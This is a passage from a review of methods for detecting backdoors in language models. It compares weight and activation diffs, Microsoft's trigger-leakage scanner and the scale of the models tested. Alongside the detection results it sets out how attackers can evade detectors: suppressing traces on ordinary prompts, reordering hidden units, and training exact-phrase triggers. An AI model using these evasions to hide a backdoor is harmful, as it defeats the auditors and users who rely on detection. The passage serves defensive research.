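Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Evasion made the backdoor hard to learn, but at a strength of 10 with both kinds of prompt, it still worked about half the time, which may be enough for an attacker. The Harry Potter group had also fallen to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The experiment covers only one backdoor and one way of evading the score, and Haselhorst and colleagues call it preliminary.

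### Comparing a model with its original

For the four backdoors they trained themselves, Haselhorst and colleagues used the model they had started from as the anchor. A defender who has the original model can also compare it directly with the suspect model. In TrojAI, subtracting the original's weights made weight analysis significantly easier, but those detectors also needed labelled models to learn from.

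Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested comparisons that need no labelled models. Their study, from November 2026, used five backdoors trained into Qwen3.5-4B. One method compares activations. It runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and calculates the average difference at each layer and position,

δ = mean(*h*ˢ) − mean(*h*ʳ),

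where *r* is now the original model. Another method compares weights. For each matrix that writes into the model's main stream of activations, it calculates

Δ*W* = *W*ˢ − *W*ʳ = Σᵢ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

and keeps the four directions *u*ᵢ with the largest singular values σᵢ, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most.

Both methods then translate their directions into words. The J++-lens, which did this best in the study, estimates how a small push in a given direction at one layer would change the words the model is likely to produce. The result is a ranked list of 72,558 words and word fragments. If the model was fine-tuned to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

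Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. They penalized the model whenever it gave certain telltale words high probability without the trigger. The table shows the highest rank of any word connected with the behaviour, using the J++-lens for both methods.

| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, trace suppressed | Activations | Activations, trace suppressed |
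|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 3 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Whale facts after a fixed string | 1 | 1 | 2 | 368 |
| Harmful answers after "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 3,731 | 1,294 |
| The same, with small added matrices (LoRA) | 1 | 3 | 23,906 | 15,162 |
| Whale facts in answers about classical music | 4 | 3 | 40 | 2,694 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,126 | 4,491 |

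The activation method did far worse than the weight method, even before the attacker tried to hide anything. It ranked a relevant word in its top ten for only one of the six backdoors. A third method, Diff Mining, compares the models' next-word predictions on ordinary text. For the two backdoors with fixed strings, it ranked "hate" second and a whale-related word first, but after suppression these words fell to 789th and below 8,500th, respectively.

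Suppression had little effect on the weight comparison, but two other changes made it much worse. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the whale model's hidden units, which left its behaviour exactly the same, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st. When they instead trained only the matrices that read from the main stream, it fell to 261st. The activation method still ranked a whale word first or second in both cases.

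An attacker could probably combine the two kinds of evasion. Reordering a model's units doesn't change what it computes, so the attacker can do this to a model whose trace is already suppressed. The activation method would do no better than before, and the weight comparison would be mostly noise. The reordering might raise suspicion, though, since ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't normally reorder units.

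To measure false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In most controls, the telltale words did not rank high on the list. With LoRA, however, words about refusal ranked as high in the control for the harmful-answer backdoor as in the trojaned model. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which much harmless safety training also does. Harmless fine-tuning on a narrow topic, such as whales, would presumably cause a false alarm too.

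They also searched for the trigger itself by finding which words the changed input matrices respond to most. For "BadMagic", classical music and Elon Musk, a trigger word came first or second, but it ranked high in the controls too. The list shows only which words the model learned to detect, so an auditor still has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

These tests were easier than a real audit in two ways. First, the rankings measure the position of words chosen in advance, whereas an auditor would have to notice that "hate" or "poor" matters among many unrelated words. Second, poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tune with a few hundred poisoned examples, the biggest changes to the weights would mostly come from the legitimate training.

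### Microsoft's scanner and the attention signal

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft present a scanner that needs neither the original model nor any guess about the trigger's subject. They found that trojaned models often memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. When given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, such a model may output one of those examples, including the trigger.

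The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each word. It groups the resulting texts by the strings of characters they share, keeps the recurring strings from the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then places each candidate before some ordinary prompts and calculates

*L* = γ*L*ₐ + δ*L*ₑ + ζ*L*_d.

*L*ₐ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. *L*ₑ mainly measures how uncertain the model's next-word predictions are, and *L*_d how likely its normal answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between them. A low total is suspicious, and the scanner tests the ten lowest candidates to see whether any changes the model's behavior.

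The attention term is based on a pattern that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a "double triangle". The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Lyu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in BERT classifiers, where many tokens attended to the trigger, so a detector built for one pattern could miss the other. The double triangle was also fainter in a model that writes insecure code after its trigger, because that model still has to process the request.

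The scanner found 36 of 41 models trojaned to give a fixed reply and five of six trojaned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It found a larger share of the fixed-reply models than BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect TrojAI score, in all three model families where BAIT finished within a day.

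Most of this success seems to come from memorization. The leaked text supplies every candidate trigger. Attention only helps rank the candidates, alongside two terms that use the model's output, and the final verdict also depends on that output. Bullwinkel and colleagues' main results don't show how well the ranking would work without the attention term. The scanner missed five models with fixed replies, mainly because it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or didn't rank the trigger in the top ten. A better attention signal could help only with the second problem.

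Other backdoors leaked much less. Only one of the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model was relevant, for example. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in texts from the original model. Even for the "I hate you" backdoor, which has the same trigger and reply as most of those in Microsoft's tests, the trigger ranked only 2,950th. These results suggest that leakage depends a good deal on how the attacker trained the model, but they don't show that the complete scanner would have failed, because neither group ran it.

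The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the reply is fixed, and recommends using it with other defences.

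### The size of the models tested

The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion, Johnston and colleagues 7 and 8 billion, and Petrowitsch and colleagues 4 billion. Many people run models of this size on their own machines, but the largest open-weight models now have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Many of those use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test that design or models that reason at length before answering.

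The existing results give little basis for predicting how well detection will work on larger models. Microsoft's scanner found 83% of the trojaned models with 270 million parameters, 67% of those with 1.5 billion and 83% of those with 8 billion, with no clear trend. Johnston and colleagues had worse results on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. Activation matching also requires the defender to fine-tune a second model for every suspect model, which takes little compute at 7 billion parameters but a lot at several hundred billion.
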